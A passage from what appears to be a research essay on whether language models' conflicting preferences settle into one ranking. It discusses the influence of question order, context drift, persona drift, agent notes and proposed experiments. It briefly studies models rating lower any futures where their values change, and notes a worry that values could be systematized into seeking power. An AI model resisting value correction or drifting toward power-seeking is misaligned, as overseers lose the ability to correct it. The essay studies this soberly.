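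The labels also mattered. For 13 of the pairs, Kang had the model reply with A or B and ran each pair twice, swapping what the letters meant. The verdict changed for four of the 13. For a pair about two American politicians in 1997, q was −0.56 with one assignment of letters and +0.92 with the other. A respondent sticking to a position should not be affected by which letter stands for Yes. Armstrong varied the order in which the prompt listed the answer words and tried True and False in place of Yes and No, but he did not use arbitrary letters, so we can't tell from his study how much of the coupling would remain after such a swap.

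## What each reading implies for whether a model's values settle

If one earlier answer can shift the next, a long series of answers could shift a model's preferences overall. Suppose a user asks a model dozens of questions about what it would choose, and some of its usual answers contradict each other. If the model keeps each new answer consistent with those already in the context, the contradictions disappear and the transcript shows a single set of preferences. Value consolidation is the process by which a system's conflicting preferences become one stable, coherent set.

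Conflicting preferences can cost an agent money. A woman who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who starts with C, will pay a little to swap it for B, then to swap B for A, then to swap A for C. She ends up with C again and less money. Noticing such losses gives an agent a reason to change its preferences and a developer a reason to train them away.

### Simplicity and conservatism

In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) describes how a mind might go from many values to a few. He defines systematization as the process by which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and overrides others.

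Ngo sees systematization as a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, his word for preserving the values and goals an agent already has. He worries that a model with values such as curiosity and gaining access to more tools might come to represent them all as gaining power over the world. He doesn't think systematization always turns out badly, and he is unsure how far it would go. Human brains are much more limited in size and data than artificial networks, so he expects early human-level systems to have less need for simple values than people do.

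The post contains no experiments, and Ngo acknowledges that simplicity and conservatism still need technical definitions. He also doesn't discuss the order in which an agent faces its conflicts. Order can matter a lot when an agent settles them one at a time, as a chat model does when it answers one question after another.

### Three questions, three rankings

Suppose a model compares three charities, A, B and C, two at a time. When each comparison comes in a separate conversation, the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. Now suppose a user asks for all three comparisons in one conversation, and the model never contradicts itself. It prefers A to B and then B to C, as usual. To stay consistent, it must then choose A over C, although it would usually pick C, so it ends up with the ranking A, B, C.

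A user who starts with a different pair is likely to get a different ranking.

| Order of the questions | Most likely ranking | Chance of that ranking | Usual preference it reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, B or C, A or C | A, B, C | 49% | C over A |
| B or C, A or C, A or B | B, C, A | 49% | A over B |
| A or C, A or B, B or C | C, A, B | 49% | B over C |

The 49% is the chance that the model gives its usual answer to both of the first two questions (0.7 × 0.7). Charity A ranks first 55% of the time if the user starts with A and B, but only 24% or 21% of the time with the other two orders.

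The order of the questions decides the ranking because the three possible rankings are equally simple, and each keeps two of the model's usual preferences and reverses one, so neither simplicity nor conservatism favours any of them. If the model preferred A to B 90% of the time, B to C 70% and C to A only 55%, conservatism would favour A, B, C, which gives up the weakest preference. A system that considered all three preferences before settling would reach that ranking whatever the user asked first. A model that settles them one at a time might not. If the user started with A and C, the model would most likely choose C over A and then A over B. To stay consistent, it would then have to put C above B, despite its 70% preference for B.

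Perfect consistency is a strong assumption, though. When the question is asked alone, the model's log-odds of choosing A over C are −0.85, so its two earlier answers would have to add more than 0.85 to make A the likelier reply, a shift of over 20 percentage points. A shift that large is near the top of the range for most of Armstrong's post-trained models, which also often moved away from the consistent reply, so a real model would probably keep part of its cycle.

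### Following the ranking into a new conversation

If the user starts a new conversation and carries over none of the text, every reading implies that the ranking is lost and the model again prefers C to A 70% of the time. The readings have different implications if some of the text is carried over.

If the model only conditions on text, its ranking of the options lasts only while the text is in its context, and whoever writes the transcript can set that ranking. An experimenter could type in the answers "B over C" and "C over A", and the model would then favour B, even though it had made neither choice itself.

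A model that is committed to its answers should defend the ranking against arguments that would have swayed it beforehand, and it should resist edits to those answers. But its ability to resist edits depends on the text. If an experimenter changes one answer, the other answers and the reasons given for them may expose the change. If the experimenter rewrites everything, no evidence of the old ranking remains, and the model can compare the new one only with its standing dispositions. Those form a cycle, so they don't clearly favour any ranking. Since models often accept inserted answers as their own, a committed model could end up defending a ranking that the experimenter wrote.

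If the commitment belongs to the trained character, the ranking of charities should hold only while that character speaks. If the operator keeps the transcript but changes the system prompt so that the model answers as a sceptical accountant, the accountant has no reason to keep the assistant's ranking. The assistant should return to it when the operator restores the old prompt.

### Whether current models have conflicts to settle

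The example needs a model whose preferences form a cycle, but *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found few cycles in large models. The researchers described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders. They fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number. The fit was better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

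The model with the three charities would form a cycle in 37% of samples (34.3% for the usual cycle plus 2.7% for its reverse). Even with no cycles in any other triple, the average would rise above 1% if more than about one triple in 37 behaved like the charities. If these results hold, the first question could decide the ranking only in a small minority of cases.

Mazeika and colleagues sampled each preference independently, so the models could not have become coherent by sticking to their earlier answers. The coherence must come from a lasting disposition formed in training. The researchers conclude that value systems have already emerged in these models. A defender of the simulator reading could accept the data and say that training produced a character with a consistent outlook.

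Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rate futures in which their own preference between two outcomes had flipped. Larger models rated these futures lower the more strongly they held the original preference. The researchers point out that this doesn't show models actively resisting changes to their values. A committed network might well answer this way, but so might a network predicting what an AI character would say about having its values rewritten.

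The question is open to criticism. The model is asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, and it could take that to mean which piece of news it would rather hear. It might prefer news of a gift to news of a stranger's recovery without being willing to trade the stranger's life for the gift. The model also has to answer A or B, even if it would rather refuse. And many of the outcomes differ so much in importance that a cycle among them would be surprising, which keeps the average low.

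Stated preferences may also be a poor guide to action. The largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions, but they were only stating what they would choose. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits utilities in a similar way and reports a gap between them and the models' behaviour. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' estimates of what people would pay add up. If a model judges that someone would pay $30 for one mug and $20 for another, it should also judge that she would pay about $10 to swap the cheaper mug for the more expensive one. They conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise such judgments. However, the models were estimating other people's tastes, so the result bears only indirectly on any values the models may have.

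In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) directly challenge the idea of a single ranking. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair in sets of 50 jokes, 50 US cities, 50 isotopes and 50 people whom a runaway car might hit. If a model has one ranking plus random noise, and usually prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. With the charities, that would be at least 70% of the time, but the model does so 30% of the time. In nearly every model and task, violations of this rule were too large for one ranking plus noise to explain, and significant violations remained when the wording and order were held fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than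 the athlete.

This doesn't completely refute Mazeika and colleagues. The test assumes equal noise for every option, but their utility function lets noise vary between outcomes, and unequal noise can break the rule without a second ranking. Unequal noise can't produce a cycle like GPT-OSS 20B's, though, because under any single utility function of this kind, the option with higher utility is chosen more than half the time. The models tested were also fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues found far more cycles in small models than in large ones.

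Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on one of them for each answer. Suppose it uses the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B equally often. It will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A two-thirds of the time each. No mixture could reach the 70% in the charity example, because a consistent ranking can satisfy at most two of the three preferences. In most cases, a formula with up to five rankings predicted comparisons not used in the fitting at least as well as a single ranking did. But for Gemma 4 31B, a single ranking fit best on three of the four tasks. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the inferred rankings are real.

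### Drift over long contexts

Real conversations contain far more text than three answers. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, then asked again after more text had built up in the context. On moral dilemmas and safety questions, the models debated another model, or another model tried to persuade them. On political questions, they read up to 80,000 words by writers of one political leaning, or material they had found through their own research. The table shows how often the models' stated positions shifted.

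| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Own research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

Grok 4 shifted the most after reading, by 27.2%. The models' actions changed too, though not always in line with what they said. After a debate, GPT-5's choices in practical tasks shifted 40.6% of the time.

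The reading results fit the view that models condition on text, since the models hadn't written any of it. When Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most relevant to each question, the shifts in Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 didn't consistently shrink or grow. The overall tone of the text seems to have mattered more than any one argument, as we would expect if pages of conservative prose led a network to predict a more conservative speaker. The study provides less evidence about whether models commit to their earlier answers, because it compares answers given with an empty context to answers given after the text had built up. It also measured the shifts immediately, so it doesn't show how long they last.

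*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used much longer histories from 57 real working sessions, mostly in programming. At various points, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy. A model would say it had no preferences after meaningless filler of the same length, but choose Python after the real session.

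In one experiment, 23 models were given the same 9,643-step session and scored from 0 to 3 on how much they still sounded like the trained assistant. Seventeen scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after filler. The change could appear by the earliest point measured. It also persisted after compaction, in which software replaces older parts of the history with a summary.

The evidence suggests that a model that starts naming favourites after hours of work is not settling into values of its own. The session came from Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, so models from other companies were reading replies they hadn't written. Unrelated sessions, and the same session in shuffled order, had a similar effect. One short scripted exchange restored the assistant's usual manner, and control exchanges suggested that the interruption mattered more than its content. Changing the transcript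 can apparently start or stop the drift.

The drift may also be more in what a model says about its preferences than in the preferences themselves. A model that claims to have no favourite language might still pick Python whenever it has to choose. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini forced-choice questions at ten points in software-engineering logs, and the models' utilities barely changed. These are old models, and the logs contained no opinions for them to stay consistent with. Still, a long technical history seems able to change what a model says about its preferences without changing which outcome it picks.

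### Whether an assigned identity stays in place

If commitment belongs to the character, it can last only as long as the character does. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks the internal states of Qwen 3 32B along a direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. GPT-5 played the user in 100 conversations on each kind of subject, with up to 15 turns each. The model stayed within the assistant's range in coding and writing, but moved well away from it when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing AI self-awareness. Ding and colleagues found drift in coding too, but over far longer sessions, and they scored the wording of replies rather than internal states. On this reading, an assistant's commitments should be more stable in conversations about coding or writing than in those about emotional problems or AI self-awareness.

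*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studies agents that run for long periods under an assigned identity. It mainly distinguishes between an identity that the network still represents and one that is speaking as "I". An agent told to be Mara, a blunt ship's engineer, might still describe Mara accurately while answering as somebody else. An identity lasted particularly well when it was in the system prompt. Otherwise, whether it lasted depended on what happened later in the interaction. Mara's values could therefore remain in the network as facts about her but no longer guide the agent's answers.

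Drift could also make values settle in a way that has little to do with the first question. An attractor is a state that conversations tend to reach from many starting points. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) links attractors to persona drift, suggesting that a model without a human partner moves toward the kind of character its training reinforced most. If so, all three orders of the charity questions might lead to the same ranking in a long enough conversation.

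### Notes and long histories

Many agents now write notes for themselves and load them at the start of the next session. A line such as "I prefer A to B and B to C" would carry the ranking into a conversation that would otherwise begin with the old cyclic preferences. If the model only conditions on text, the ranking lasts as long as the file does, and anyone who can edit the file can change it.

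Notes could weaken commitment while preserving the ranking. They usually come back in a system prompt, user message or tool output, outside the assistant turn. Li and colleagues found that some models treat a message differently depending on whether it is in the assistant turn. A model that relies on this signal should hold less firmly to its notes than to its own replies, unless the words "I prefer" compensate for the notes' placement.

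A short note also tends to record the agent's conclusion without the background. In the next session, the agent reads that it prefers A to C, but not that it usually prefers C when asked directly, or that the ranking depended on a user's opening question. Each decision that follows the note adds more text that agrees with it. Under the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, each addition strengthens the evidence, but by less than the one before. The ranking could therefore become more fixed over weeks of work without any commitment to it. Training on such text could make the effect persist when the text is no longer in context, much as Ngo suggests that training might distil a model's reasoning about trade-offs into its parameters.

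### Observations that would favour each reading

An experimenter could let a model form a ranking in one conversation and then interfere with it.

| What the experimenter does | If the model only continues the text | If the network is committed | If the assistant character is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits the ranking to another model | Much the same pull | Weaker pull | Weaker pull |
| Keeps the transcript but assigns a new character | Much the same pull | The ranking holds | The ranking lapses until the assistant returns |
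| Argues against the ranking | Gives way about as easily as if another model had made it | Holds out better | Holds out better while the assistant speaks |

The second row matters most for whether a network's values have settled, because it distinguishes the network from the character. The argument in the last row needs a control group of models that have formed no ranking.

Another test is to change the order of the questions. Suppose a model has the three equally common rankings that Chawla and colleagues' account would suggest. If it uses one of them for a whole conversation, its first answer is evidence about which one, and its later answers will be consistent with the first. The ranking A, B, C will then come up a third of the time whichever question comes first. If the model instead answers each question afresh and keeps only to what it has already said, A, B, C will come up 44% of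 the time when the user starts with A and B, and 15% of the time otherwise.

If the order of the questions changed the answers, that would be evidence against the idea that the network is only inferring which consistent speaker it is portraying. It wouldn't show that the network itself is committed, because the network might be portraying a speaker who makes up his mind as he goes along. An experimenter could check this by repeating the questions with a different character in the system prompt. GPT-OSS 20B would be a convenient first model because it is open-weight and Chawla and colleagues have already found a cycle in its choices between the athlete, the executive and the old woman. A few hundred runs of each order would show whether the opening question affects whom it sacrifices.
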